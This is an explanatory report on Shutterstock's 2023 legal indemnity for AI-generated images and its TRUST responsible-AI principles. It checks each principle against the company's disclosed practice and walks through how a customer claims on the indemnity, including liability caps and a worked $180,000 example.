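# Shutterstock's responsible-AI principles and its legal indemnity for AI-generated images

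## What Shutterstock promised in 2023 and how it presented the promises

Shutterstock is a New York company that licenses photographs, illustrations, video and music. Since January 2023 it has also run an AI image generator, which makes new pictures from typed descriptions. In a press release of 6 July, Shutterstock (2023) offered to protect its larger business customers against legal claims over pictures from that generator. Customers take up this legal promise under their contracts. On 9 November, Shutterstock (2023) published five principles for responsible AI under the acronym TRUST, a policy statement addressed to the rest of the industry as well as to its own customers.

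### Licences, warranties and indemnities

A stock image company sells licences to use images in stated ways. The photographers and artists who upload the images, called contributors, keep ownership of them and receive a royalty when a customer buys a licence. Under Shutterstock's *Terms of Service*, which govern purchases on the website, a standard image licence lets a business put a picture on its site, in online advertising or on packaging, and print it up to 500,000 times. An enhanced licence removes that limit and also allows the image to be used on merchandise for sale.

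Customers pay Shutterstock partly for some confidence that nobody will sue over an image. Its contract includes a warranty, which is a contractual statement that something is true. Shutterstock warrants, among other things, that an unaltered image used as the licence allows will not infringe anyone's copyright or trademark or violate anyone's privacy. The contract also includes an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of legal claim. If an outsider's claim against the customer shows that the warranty was false, Shutterstock covers the customer's direct damages and reasonable legal fees, up to a maximum called the liability cap. The website terms set this cap at $10,000 for a standard image licence and $250,000 for an enhanced one. Enterprise customers, which are businesses with negotiated accounts, have their own agreements.

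Shutterstock offered legal cover for its images before it offered AI-generated ones. Shutterstock (2009) announced on 20 October that it would guarantee every file in its library, then about 8.5 million images, for up to $10,000 in legal costs and damages. Jon Oringer, the founder and then chief executive, called claims "extremely rare". The 2023 offer extended the same kind of cover to AI-generated images, which no contributor had supplied and which Shutterstock's staff reviewed only if the customer asked.

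### Two kinds of lawsuit

Generated images expose a business to two kinds of legal claim. One is a training claim, which alleges that someone infringed copyright by copying works to train an AI model. Getty Images, another large stock company, filed one in London in January 2023 against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the news site Voicebot's report *Shutterstock Launches AI Text-to-Image Generator Powered by OpenAI’s DALL-E* (2023), the dispute concerned images that Stability had gathered from the web without their creators' knowledge, some of them from Getty's servers. Days before Getty filed, a group of artists sued Stability AI and two other image platforms in California.

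An output claim alleges that a generated picture itself infringes a copyright, a trademark or a person's rights. For example, if a drinks company publishes a generated poster with a figure that closely resembles a film studio's cartoon character, the studio can sue the company. Careful licensing of the training data makes such a resemblance less likely, but it does not rule it out or give the company a defense if it occurs.

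Business customers had reason to worry about both training claims and output claims in 2023, because the law was unsettled and lawsuits were increasing. A training claim is brought against the developer, but a company that had used the developer's images in a campaign could not be sure of staying out of the dispute. Mc Gowran (2023), in *Shutterstock expands legal protection for AI-created image use*, recalled that Jonathan Løw, co-founder of the image company JumpStory, had warned in 2022 that the legal risk could in some cases fall on the end user. In an output claim, the customer is the obvious defendant because it published the picture. Legal experts told the advertising trade site Digiday that companies hesitated most over public-facing material such as advertisements. Digiday's article, *By adding human review of AI content, Shutterstock expands indemnity*, appeared a week after two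 new lawsuits against OpenAI.

This caution cost Shutterstock sales. Paul Hennessy, its chief executive, told investors on 1 August 2023 that users had made more than 35 million images with the generator since January but were not downloading them in place of ordinary stock "in any meaningful way". In Insider Monkey's *Shutterstock, Inc. (NYSE:SSTK) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Hennessy blames worries about indemnification and intellectual property, along with pictures that did not yet look real enough. An indemnity could ease only the legal worries.

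### From the OpenAI partnership to TRUST

Shutterstock began working with OpenAI, the developer of the image model DALL-E, in 2021. On 25 October 2022, it announced that it was expanding the partnership (Shutterstock, 2022). It said customers would soon be able to generate images with DALL-E on Shutterstock's site, and a new Contributor Fund would pay artists whose work had helped train the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement that data licensed from Shutterstock had been "critical to the training of DALL-E".

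Shutterstock opened its AI image generator to all customers on 25 January 2023. At the launch, Shutterstock (2023) described the generator's images as "worry-free" and "ethically created", but the announcement contains no indemnity. The general indemnity came more than five months later.

Shutterstock says that in May 2023 it indemnified an AI-generated image that a "global technology customer" used for an online developer conference, and that shortly afterwards it did the same for a cable network's forthcoming television series. It named neither client. On 6 July it extended the offer to every enterprise customer, on request and subject to a review of the image by its staff.

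TRUST followed on 9 November. Its five principles are:

- Training: Shutterstock will train AI only on properly licensed data.
- Royalties: it will compensate artists fairly.
- Uplift: it will promote representation that reflects the world.
- Safeguards: it will control what the generator can produce and protect customers.
- Transparency: it will be open by default, marking AI-generated content off from human work.

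Under Safeguards, Shutterstock also made a distinction in its legal cover that the July announcement had left out. It wrote that all licences of AI-generated content include protection against claims over how the model was trained. Enterprise customers "can also receive" the protection that comes with ordinary stock images, which extends to claims over the generated image itself. On that wording, someone who bought an image on the website's standard terms was promised only the first kind of protection. In June 2026, Shutterstock was still advertising "indemnification backed by human review" to enterprise customers, by then on a platform that draws on several AI models (Shutterstock, 2026).

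### "Without worrying"

Two Shutterstock executives described the offer differently in July. John Lapham, the general counsel, said that business professionals were "seeking more assurance" and that the company had "always sought to manage risk" for its customers. Jeff Cunning, the vice president of product, went much further, saying that customers could now use AI content from the platform for any purpose "without worrying about copyright infringement or ethical issues".

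Lapham's version fits what an indemnity is, but Cunning's does not, especially in its last three words. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the same warranty would trigger both the AI indemnity and the cover for any other licensed image. That warranty concerns infringement, privacy and publicity rights, breaches of US law, defamation and obscenity. It does not mention ethics. If the public attacks an advertiser for using a generator instead of hiring a photographer, or if artists complain that the Contributor Fund pays them too little, the advertiser has suffered no loss that Shutterstock agreed to cover. The company can argue that it deals with the ethical questions in other ways, by licensing its training data and paying contributors. But a customer would have to check that claim, and the indemnity does not compensate the customer if the claim turns out to be wrong.

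Even on copyright the phrase is too strong. A business with an indemnity can still be sued, and it then has to rely on someone else to pay. In the same July announcement, Shutterstock acknowledged that it did not review customers' generated images "en masse", so the new offer did not cover images that nobody had submitted for review. It also wrote that review "will ensure" that AI content creates no additional risk for the customer, although a few paragraphs earlier it had stated only an "intent to protect". Claude Alexandre, a vice president at the software company Adobe, was more accurate when announcing a similar offer that June: "risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification" (Fast Company Middle East, *Adobe is so confident its Firefly generative AI won’t breach copyright*).

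### A checklist for other companies

The July offer was aimed at buyers, particularly the lawyers and compliance staff who could veto a purchase, while the November announcement was for a wider audience. Shutterstock presented TRUST as a guide for "brands and agencies seeking a framework for responsible AI" and as an "action-driven checklist" for companies experimenting with AI. Alessandra Sala, its senior director of AI and data science, said that others in the industry could follow the principles on "their own responsible AI journeys". The company took the same message to an event at the Museum of Contemporary Art in Sydney. *The Ethics Of Generative AI*, an article in the Australian advertising trade magazine B&T, repeated whole sentences of the press release. It also reported the advice of Dade Orgeron, a Shutterstock vice president, to work with partners "as committed to ethical progress"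 as to artistic and technical excellence, and he clearly counted Shutterstock among them. The framework was a sales argument as well as a set of commitments, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

The TRUST framework has few specifics that another company could use as a checklist. Shutterstock set no rate at which pay becomes fair and no target for representation, and it named no outside body to verify any of the five principles. Its most definite commitment is to label AI images to named technical standards. Shutterstock imposed the principles on itself, and nothing in the announcement makes them a term of any customer's contract. Coverage could make the framework sound firmer than it was, as when McKay wrote in *Shutterstock Codifies its Ethical AI Practices with New TRUST Framework* that TRUST "bans training on unlicensed data".

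Shutterstock wrote that TRUST reflected core commitments it had "actively upheld over the last two decades". This is reasonable for some of them, since the company has always licensed contributors' work and paid royalties on it. The customer guarantee was fourteen years old in 2023. The AI commitments are newer. Shutterstock formed its subsidiary Shutterstock.AI on 27 July 2021, partly to "commercialize data assets" in its library, and put its first series of training datasets on Amazon's data marketplace two days later (Shutterstock, 2021). Hennessy told investors that revenue from data licensing was $4 million in 2021 and $34 million in the first half of 2023. The Contributor Fund dates from October 2022.

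Sala's statement that "we've always trained on properly licensed data" can only cover the period since Shutterstock began training AI. That may have been somewhat before 2021, because Hennessy had spoken in 2022 of a "long history" of using AI throughout the business. Still, the questions TRUST is meant to answer come from the sale of training data and generated images. In November 2023, Shutterstock had been selling training data for a little over two years and generated images for less than one year.

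### The customer survey

In its November announcement, Shutterstock cited a survey of its enterprise customers to show that buyers cared about legal safety. It reported that more than 60 percent of respondents said a guarantee of safe commercial use was their most important criterion in choosing an AI platform. The announcement did not give the sample size, the survey dates, the wording of the question, the answer options or the number of customers who declined to answer.

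Shutterstock was more open about the source of its figures in January than in August. When it launched the generator in January, it cited a survey of more than 3,000 customers and contributors, in which 45 percent of the customers and 35 percent of the contributors were already using generative AI. In August, Hennessy told investors that "research suggests" 93 percent of enterprise customers consider indemnification an important factor when choosing a vendor, and that 45 percent see liability as the biggest barrier to using the technology. Hennessy did not say whose research it was.

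Another weakness of the 60 percent figure is that the respondents were already Shutterstock customers. People who pay for licensed pictures when free ones are easy to find probably care more than most about legal safety. The general direction of the finding is believable, since customers were generating millions of images but not using them in campaigns. But the figure is weak evidence, and it does not measure what businesses in general wanted.

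### Who was first

Shutterstock wrote in July 2023 that it had "led the market" in indemnifying AI images. Shutterstock (2023) also claimed "the first AI image generator with indemnification" in the caption of a picture distributed with the announcement. By November it was describing itself as the first to bring "commercially safe AI" to the industry.

Adobe has a strong competing claim to have been first. On 8 June 2023, four weeks before Shutterstock's general offer, Adobe (2023) announced that enterprises could obtain an indemnity for images from "certain Firefly-powered workflows" (Firefly is Adobe's image generator). Nellis (2023), in *Adobe pushes Firefly AI into big business, with financial cover*, reported for Reuters that Adobe gave no financial or legal details. Creative Bloq (2023), a design magazine, called it the first time a company had offered such a policy for AI-generated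 content. Much of the press therefore treated Shutterstock as the follower in July. Voicebot titled its report *Shutterstock Follows Adobe in Offering Legal Protection* (2023), and PetaPixel, in *Shutterstock is Granting Legal Protection to its Generative AI Users* (2023), described the company as following suit. Digiday wrote that the move put Shutterstock "on par" with Adobe.

Shutterstock's answer relies on the indemnities it says it gave two clients in May. Cunning told VentureBeat that the company had announced them at its conference that month. Shutterstock (2023) advertised an online showcase for 17 May, three weeks before Adobe's announcement, with a panel, a conversation with an artist and a product demonstration by Cunning. The published programme does not mention indemnity, though Cunning may well have brought it up in the demonstration. Both clients are unnamed and neither contract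 is public, so the only evidence for the May agreements is the company's word.

If Shutterstock's account is true, it was indemnifying individual customers before Adobe, although Adobe announced an offer to businesses generally before Shutterstock did. Shutterstock may also have been the first with a general offer that customers could use, because its generator had been open since January and Adobe scheduled Firefly for enterprise for the second half of 2023. "Led the market" is defensible on that reading. The claim to be "the first AI image generator with indemnification" holds only if the offer began with two private deals, or if the test is availability rather than announcement, and Shutterstock did not say which it meant.

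## Checking the five TRUST principles against Shutterstock's practice

Shutterstock named no outside body to verify TRUST, so readers can check the principles only by comparing them with what the company, its partners and its contributors have disclosed elsewhere.

### Training

Under Training, Shutterstock committed to train its own AI models only on properly licensed content and to require its AI partners "to uphold the same standard". It did not define "properly licensed", which ordinarily means that the owner of each image, or someone acting for the owner, has permitted its use. A list of the data sources for every model on the platform, with the licence for each source, would show that Shutterstock keeps these commitments, while a partner's admission that it trained on images gathered without permission would show that they had not been met.

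OpenAI came close to such an admission about DALL·E 2, the model behind Shutterstock's first generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI cleaned a training set of "hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet". OpenAI removed violent and sexual images and then near-duplicates, but none of the steps described involved checking for permission. OpenAI did license some of its training data from Shutterstock, but that part, however important, does not make the whole set licensed.

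Accounts differ on how large that part was. Shutterstock tells contributors that its partners' technology "was trained using datasets licensed from Shutterstock", which would be true even if Shutterstock had supplied only a small fraction of the data. The consulting firm Deloitte, which interviewed Shutterstock's director of innovation in May 2023, wrote that OpenAI's DALL-E models "are primarily trained" on Shutterstock's library. OpenAI's post gives no breakdown to check this against, and "primarily" would still allow for other sources. On a product page, Shutterstock went further and described its AI as "trained on proprietary data".

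The company's best defence is a statement from 2022. According to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*, a spokesperson told New Scientist that Shutterstock's version of DALL-E would learn only from images licensed on its site. A separate model was feasible, since the library held about 615 million images by 2023. *An Image Generator That Pays Artists*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, partly supports the claim by describing a generator based on DALL·E 2, built with LG AI Research and trained on work by Shutterstock's artists. If that model existed, the early generator met the standard regardless of what OpenAI did elsewhere.

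Shutterstock's later statements make a separate model look less likely. In July 2023, Shutterstock (2023) called the product its "DALL·E-powered AI Image Generator", and its explanation to contributors credits "the best technology from our partners" without mentioning a special version. Upgrading to DALL·E 3 would not have solved the problem either. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which OpenAI published five weeks before Shutterstock published TRUST, describes the sources of the model's training images as "publicly available and licensed". An image can be publicly available without its owner having agreed to its use in training. Unless Shutterstock can document a separate model, OpenAI's account contradicts the Training principle.

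### The models on the 2026 platform

By 2026, Shutterstock was depending on more partners. In April, Shutterstock (2026) launched a video generator with models from "Google, Runway, and more". Runway also supplies one of the engines in Shutterstock's image generator. In June, Shutterstock introduced Model Match, which automatically sends each prompt to the model "best suited to the creative task". The company did not name the models it chooses among, so a customer who wants to check the models' training data must first ask which models are used.

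Google discloses little about its Veo video models, and Shutterstock did not specify which Google model it uses. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the training set as "audio, video, and image data" and identifies no source. A week before Shutterstock's April launch, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for the newer Veo 3.1 Lite that refers readers to the Veo 3 card. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* identifies YouTube videos as one source for Veo 3 and reports that the people who post them cannot opt out. Even if YouTube's terms of service give Google a licence, as it may argue, that would not help with footage uploaded without the owner's permission, and video creators would still have less choice than Shutterstock gives its own contributors.

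Runway has a better claim to using licensed data, at least in part, because it has bought training data from Shutterstock since early 2024. Shutterstock also lists OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs among the companies it supplies. These purchases do not show what other data the developers used. VentureBeat's *Runway faces backlash after report of copying AI video training data* relays a report by the news site 404 Media about a spreadsheet leaked by a former Runway employee. The spreadsheet allegedly showed plans to train on the YouTube channels of thousands of media companies, including Disney, Netflix and Pixar. The allegation concerns Runway's Gen-3 model, and Runway (2025) had moved on to Gen-4.5 by December 2025.

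The EU's AI Act gives customers another way to check, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 such summaries, many of them vague or incomplete, and 46 models that appeared to lack one. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) acknowledges that the company crawled "a broad range of publicly available online material" for its Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes image models. The summary does not cover Veo, and Shutterstock's announcements do not show that its platform offers those Gemini models. Still, a customer could ask Shutterstock for the name of each model it offers and the matching summary.

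Shutterstock did not mention TRUST in its April or June announcement. It advertised "rights-cleared" data with "clear data provenance" in both, but that phrase describes the datasets it sells to AI developers, not the data those developers used for the models Shutterstock now resells. TRUST may still be in force, since a company can keep a policy without repeating it in every press release. A customer who relies on the Training principle should get written confirmation that it applies to every partner model.

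### The opt-out

TRUST's Training principle also includes contributors' right to keep their work out of data deals. Shutterstock reported in November 2023 that only about 1 percent of contributors had opted out.

Shutterstock added the opt-out in January 2023, eighteen months after its first dataset sales. It applies only to future datasets, so it came too late for artists whose pictures were in the data OpenAI licensed in 2021. Shutterstock says its contributor terms already let it use uploaded work to develop new products, and that it posted information in its help centre when the datasets launched. Freethink reported that the artists whose work OpenAI licensed were apparently unaware of the deal at the time. Both accounts could be accurate, because few people read a help centre unprompted and a general notice about datasets may not have named the buyer.

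Shutterstock includes contributors' work unless they change a setting, so a low opt-out rate is not good evidence of consent. Suppose that out of every 100 contributors, 50 no longer log in, 20 log in but have never noticed the setting, 29 know about it and approve, and one opts out. The opt-out rate would be 1 percent, the same as if the other 99 had knowingly agreed. PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal* (2026) suggests, without evidence, that some contributors may also fear retaliation from the platform.

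The figure also counts contributors rather than images, and one contributor may have five images while another has 50,000. The share of images withdrawn and the share of active contributors who had seen the setting would be more informative. An opt-in system would settle the matter, but it would probably leave Shutterstock with much less data to sell.

### Royalties

In its second principle, Shutterstock promises "royalties that compensate artists fairly". Payment records can show whether artists received money. To judge whether the amount was fair, a contributor would need a standard of fairness and would have to know at least the total paid and how Shutterstock divided it.

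Shutterstock has published an outline of how it pays contributors when it sells a dataset. It sets aside a share of the price, at what it calls a "20% average corporate royalty rate", and divides that share according to how much of each contributor's content and metadata the dataset contains. If a dataset of 10 million images sells for $1 million, contributors together get $200,000, and someone who supplied 1,000 of the images gets about $20. Shutterstock puts this money into the Contributor Fund, along with contributors' earnings from downloads of AI-generated images, and pays it out periodically.

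Shutterstock has paid artists. It issued the first earnings from the OpenAI datasets in the last quarter of 2022, but Gizmodo could not establish how many people had received money or how much. By November 2023, Shutterstock said it had paid "hundreds of thousands of artists", but did not give the total amount. Contributors cannot check their own payments because their earnings page shows only a sum, while the record of which images went into which dataset stays in Shutterstock's internal database.

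The stock photographer Robert Kneschke estimated the total of Shutterstock's May 2023 payout from individual payments. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million*, he asked 58 other photographers what they had received and divided each payment by the number of images in that person's portfolio. The median was $0.0069 per image and the average was $0.0078. He multiplied the median by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to get about $4.24 million. Shutterstock had not responded to PetaPixel's request to confirm the numbers when the article appeared.

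The estimate is rough. It relies on 58 photographers, a tiny sample of the people paid, and Kneschke did not select them at random. The highest payment per image was more than five times the median. The estimate also uses the median, although a total should be calculated from an average. The average would have given about $4.8 million, but even that gives a photographer with 500 images the same weight as one with 50,000. The calculation also assumes that the whole library earned money at the same rate, although Shutterstock keeps some premium collections out of its datasets.

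Kneschke's estimate seems plausible when compared with Shutterstock's own figures. At a 20 percent royalty, a payout of $4.24 million implies about $21 million in sales. At the same rate, contributors would receive $6.8 million of the $34 million in data-licensing revenue for the first half of 2023. The comparison cannot confirm the estimate, because the periods do not match exactly and the 20 percent rate comes from a page last updated in October 2024.

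A photographer with the survey's median portfolio of 2,112 images, paid at the median rate, would have received only about $15 for half a year. Kneschke thought this was not fair compensation. *An Image Generator That Pays Artists* had predicted "minuscule" payouts for most contributors, because a small part of the company's revenue would be split across hundreds of millions of images.

In Shutterstock's favour, the payment comes on top of ordinary royalties, and many artists whose work trained other image generators received nothing. The 20 percent rate also falls within the 15 to 40 percent that contributors earn on ordinary licences, but it is near the bottom of that range, which contributors already disliked. PhotographyTalk reports that when Shutterstock introduced the range in June 2020, the payment for a typical subscription download fell from $0.25–$0.38 to $0.10–$0.14. Every contributor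 also drops back to the lowest rate each January. The same article wrongly attributes the $0.0078 average to the six-year data licence that Shutterstock agreed with OpenAI in July 2023. Kneschke's figures come from a payout two months earlier.

Murphy (2023), in *Is there a way to pay content creators*, points out that nobody can trace a generated picture back to particular training images, so nobody can measure what each artist contributed to it. Shutterstock pays by volume instead, which is workable, but a distinctive photograph earns no more than a routine one. Murphy credits the company with being more open than its competitors but adds that "any compensation isn't the same as fair compensation". When a customer uses AI to edit an existing stock picture, the original artist is known, and Shutterstock pays that artist the whole royalty.

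The fund also leaves out some of the people whose work made the generator possible. If OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on images from across the internet, many of the creators never contributed to Shutterstock, and the company has no arrangement for paying them.

### Uplift

Shutterstock promised to "uplift and promote representation that reflects the world". Evidence that it has done so would include the money spent on underrepresented artists, changes in who appears in the library, and tests of whom the generator depicts when a prompt doesn't specify gender or race.

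The main programme is the Create Fund, which gives historically excluded artists financial and professional support. Shutterstock described its aims in July 2023 but gave no budget or number of recipients. In AI for Good's *Ensuring AI…doesn’t leave anyone behind* (2023), Sala said whenever Shutterstock builds a model, "we audit the data resources for diversity" and then audit the model for bias, but she gave no results. TRUST cites the company's partnership with AI for Good, a United Nations programme, as part of its work on Uplift. Shutterstock also sponsored the summit where Sala spoke.

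Shutterstock's partners have published more specific findings. In OpenAI's tests, a model trained on unfiltered data tended to show men for the prompt "a ceo", and a model trained after violent and sexual images were filtered out showed men almost exclusively. The filters had removed a larger share of captions containing "woman" than of captions containing "man". OpenAI reduced the distortion by giving extra weight to the kinds of images it had removed too often. Google found that Veo 3 "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when a prompt does not specify race. If Shutterstock offers Veo 3, audits of its own models and data will not correct that skew.

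### Safeguards

Under Safeguards, Shutterstock promises not only legal protection but also "multi-layered content controls" that "help to prevent" adult, offensive and violent images. Someone could test these controls by measuring what share of a fixed set of prohibited prompts gets through and what share of harmless prompts the filters block. Shutterstock published neither rate with TRUST.

Filtering training data, one of these layers, involves a trade-off. OpenAI reported that it set its filters to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, and that they removed about 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless. Google reported finding content-policy violations when it tested Veo 3 and said it had dealt with specific issues before launch. Model Match can send similar prompts to different models, and good results from one would be little evidence of how the others perform, so a customer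 would need results for the whole platform.

### Transparency

In the last principle, Shutterstock promises "a clear distinction between AI-generated and human-created content". It bars contributors from uploading AI-generated work to its core library and says it labels all AI-generated content.

Shutterstock gives contributors two reasons for banning AI-generated uploads. Nobody can prove individual ownership of an AI-generated picture, and Shutterstock usually cannot tell which model made it, so it cannot ensure that the artists behind the training data get paid. The concern about payment also applies to Shutterstock's own generator, because OpenAI's training images came from across the internet. Shutterstock still adds pictures made with its generator to its collection, where other customers can license them. How well the ban works depends on how well reviewers spot AI images that contributors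 pass off as their own. An outsider could test this by submitting a known mixture of photographs and generated images.

The labels follow two standards. IPTC metadata can record that an image came from AI, while C2PA attaches a signed history of how someone made and edited a file, so that software can detect tampering. In July 2023, Shutterstock said it intended to add C2PA to its generator, and by November it wrote that it was already labeling everything. A customer can check this by downloading a generated image and opening it in a C2PA viewer. Taking a screenshot usually removes the label, as does uploading the image to a website that strips metadata. Google also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that does not depend on metadata, to Veo's output. Neither the label nor the watermark identifies the works used to train the model.

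## How a customer gets the indemnity and claims on it

TRUST is a policy statement, so a customer sued over an image has to rely on its contract with Shutterstock. An enterprise customer gets full indemnity for an AI-generated image only if it asks for a review first, and it can later lose that indemnity through ordinary mistakes.

### From prompt to cover

The customer starts by generating the image on Shutterstock's site. Shutterstock limited its July 2023 offer to images "created and licensed on shutterstock.com", so an image made with DALL-E on OpenAI's website would not qualify, even if the same model produced it.

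Next, the customer licenses the image and asks for a human review. In November 2023, Shutterstock described this as a review of "licensed content", which suggests that the customer pays before the review. Shutterstock did not say in either announcement whether it refunds the customer when a reviewer rejects an image, so a buyer should ask.

Jeff Cunning told Digiday that most reviews took a day or two on average and that Shutterstock could also offer an "express review". Digiday gave no time or price for the express review. A design team that generates 40 versions of a picture would do best to pick one before submitting it for review.

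If the image passes review, Shutterstock said, the customer receives "the same protections that exist in their current agreement". The agreement's liability cap therefore applies to the generated image too. A business whose agreement covers photographs up to $10,000 gets up to $10,000 of cover for its AI image. Shutterstock called the offer "full indemnification", but the amount depends on the contract, so "full" can only describe the kinds of claim covered.

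Finally, if somebody objects to the image, the published terms require the customer to notify Shutterstock within five business days.

These details come from 2023, when the generator made only still images. Shutterstock promised "clear licensing" when it launched a video generator in April 2026, but gave no indemnity terms. In June, it advertised indemnification for "AI-generated content", which could include video. A customer who wants cover for a generated video would be safer getting that in writing.

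### What a reviewer can catch

According to Digiday, the reviewers look for potential copyright issues. The warranty behind the indemnity also covers trademarks, privacy and publicity rights (a person's control over commercial use of their likeness), so a sensible reviewer would also look for logos and recognisable people. Shutterstock has experience with such checks, and *Content Review*, its set of help pages for contributors, includes restrictions on uploading logos and advice on avoiding trademarks.

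A reviewer should notice a famous cartoon character, a sportswear logo on a shirt or a film star's face, since most people would recognise these at once. A reviewer experienced with stock images would also spot less obvious problems, such as a distinctive product design.

A close copy of an obscure photograph is much harder to catch. Copyright protects obscure photographs as well as famous ones, but a reviewer who has never seen the original has no reason to be suspicious. An image search might find the original if it is in Shutterstock's library or online, but probably not if it appeared only in a small-edition book. A generated face can also resemble a private person whom no reviewer would know.

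Reviewers also have less information about a generated image than about a photograph, because there is no photographer to ask for proof of ownership or for a model release, which is a signed permission from the person in the picture.

Reviewers will presumably reject an image with an obvious problem, so the indemnity matters most for the problems they miss. A successful review does not prove that an image is safe.

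### Three levels of protection

Shutterstock described three levels of legal protection under the Safeguards principle in November 2023:

| Level | Who gets it | What Shutterstock promised |
|---|---|---|
| Training cover | Everyone who licenses AI-generated content | Protection against liability over AI training |
| Stock-image cover | Enterprise customers, who can request a human review | The same protections as for traditional stock images |
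| Extra assurance | "Special cases" | "An additional asset assurance" |

Indemnity for claims about training data helps a customer if, for example, an artist whose work was used to train the model sues businesses that used the model's images, but it does not help against a claim about the content of a generated image.

Shutterstock's published warranty is poorly suited to covering claims about AI training. It promises that an image "will not" infringe copyright, but a training claim concerns copies that the developer made before the image existed. An image that resembles nothing in the training data could satisfy the warranty even if the model's developer infringed copyright during training. A customer relying on cover for training claims would want contract wording that mentions training.

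Shutterstock did not explain the extra assurance. The name probably comes from a product it launched three years earlier. *Introducing Asset Assurance™, a Safeguard for Brands using Powerful Editorial Imagery* (2020) describes a Shutterstock service that let brands use news and archive pictures in advertisements. The company's editorial and legal experts would review the planned use and make sure the client had the necessary indemnification. If the AI version works the same way, it covers a particular campaign as well as the image, which would suit a risky use such as a national advertisement with a lifelike face.

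Shutterstock's statements about customers on the website's standard terms are inconsistent. *Content Policy Updates*, a Shutterstock help page for contributors, assures customers of "protections and coverage issued under Shutterstock licenses" for AI-generated content. Mireles's *Shutterstock License Guide*, an article on the photography site Shotkit, also says that AI-generated images work the same way as stock photographs under the licence. But the November 2023 announcement offered that treatment only to enterprise customers, so a small business should assume it has only training cover unless Shutterstock confirms otherwise.

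### The published terms

Shutterstock does not publish the contracts it negotiates with enterprise customers. Its enterprise page, Shutterstock Premier, advertises "full indemnification" without stating the terms. The closest public guide is the website's *Terms of Service*. The company told VentureBeat that the warranty in those terms would also govern the AI indemnity.

Those terms took effect on 17 May 2022, eight months before the image generator opened, and Shutterstock still listed that version as current after it announced TRUST. A copy from April 2024 does not mention AI. It refers subscribers to Shutterstock's services to separate software-as-a-service terms, so a customer should ask whether those apply to the AI tools. Adobe's terms for generating images within its stock service are more explicit. They define "Indemnified Firefly Output", so customers can check whether a particular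 image qualifies.

Shutterstock warrants images only in their "original unaltered form" and only when the customer's use fully complies with the terms and the law. For a generated image, "original" presumably means the file as the customer downloaded it. Shutterstock also promises that its contributors have granted it all the necessary rights in the content, but this promise is poorly suited to generated images because no contributor supplied them.

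Shutterstock promises to defend the customer and pay direct damages and legal fees, but not lost profits or other indirect losses. The customer must also have kept to this agreement and every other agreement it has with Shutterstock. For instance, if a company had broken the terms by letting a second employee use a single-user account, Shutterstock could refuse to pay a later claim. The terms also make the customer responsible for costs that its breach causes Shutterstock.

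Customers may not use an image "in a manner that infringes" anyone's intellectual property. If Shutterstock applied this restriction literally, it could treat publishing an infringing image as a breach by the customer and never have to pay an infringement claim. A fairer reading is that the restriction concerns what the customer does with an otherwise lawful image, such as using it to imitate a competitor's packaging.

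The customer must notify Shutterstock in writing within five business days of when the customer knew, or reasonably should have known, of a claim or threatened claim. A photographer's email threatening a claim can therefore start the deadline long before a lawsuit. The notice must describe how the customer used the image, identify the person complaining and include any correspondence. The customer must email it to Shutterstock's legal department and send a paper copy to New York by certified mail or overnight courier.

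Shutterstock may take over the defence of a claim, including any settlement. The customer has to cooperate and can take part at its own expense. Shutterstock will not pay for legal work that the customer commissioned before Shutterstock had a reasonable opportunity to assess the claim. Once the customer learns of a claim, it must, at its own expense, delete the file and, if possible, stop using the image. If Shutterstock withdraws an image, it offers a comparable one free.

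Shutterstock's indemnity excludes losses that result from changes to the image or from the context in which the customer uses it. A generated portrait might be harmless on a company's website but cause trouble in an advertisement that presents the person as a satisfied patient. The terms already forbid customers from portraying anyone in a stock image as ill.

The indemnity is limited to $10,000 for a standard image licence and $250,000 for an enhanced one, and legal fees count towards these limits. For video, the limit is $10,000 under either licence. Licensing or using the same image several times does not raise the limit.

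Shutterstock has described the scope of the caps in two ways. On its licence comparison page, it offers up to $250,000 "per image". But *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's 2025 accounts, gives the standard maximum as $10,000 to any one customer "for all claims". On that wording, a customer facing claims over two images would have at most $10,000 for both. The website terms, which are the actual contract for website customers, attach the cap to each licence, so those customers have the better argument for separate limits. Enterprise customers would have to check their own agreements.

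Some enterprise customers have much higher limits. *Commitments and Contingencies* confirms that Shutterstock gives certain customers unlimited indemnification. Mireles describes two enterprise licences: Premier, which has no cap, and Media, which has a cap of "10K or 50% Spend". She does not say whether the higher or lower figure applies, or over what period Shutterstock measures the spending. By contrast, Getty Images' *Unlock endless possibilities for ideation & content creation* advertises indemnification for its AI generator starting at $50,000 per generated image.

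When an advertising agency uses an image for a client, the client may be the one that gets sued. In July 2023, Shutterstock promised that reviewed images would create no additional risk for customers "or their clients". But the website terms give no rights to third parties, so a client could not claim under them directly. The agency should ask Shutterstock to name the client in the contract.

### A claim for $180,000

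Suppose a travel company generates a picture of a lighthouse for a brochure cover, and Shutterstock's reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. A photographer then shows that the image closely copies a picture from a book that sold a few hundred copies. Shutterstock settles with her for $120,000, and the reasonable legal fees are $60,000, for a total of $180,000.

Assume that the company used the image unaltered, gave notice on time and has a contract that covers reviewed AI images on the same terms as the website's, apart from the cap. The cap then decides who pays:

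| Contract | Shutterstock pays | Travel company pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10,000 cap | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| $250,000 cap | $180,000 | $0 |
| No cap | $180,000 | $0 |

With a $10,000 cap, the indemnity would cover only a sixth of the legal fees and none of the settlement. Shutterstock could also control the settlement even though the travel company paid most of the money. A customer with a low cap should try to negotiate the right to approve any settlement.

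The capped and uncapped contracts give the same result here because they differ only when a claim costs more than $250,000. If the total were $300,000, the company would pay $50,000 under the capped contract and nothing under the uncapped one.

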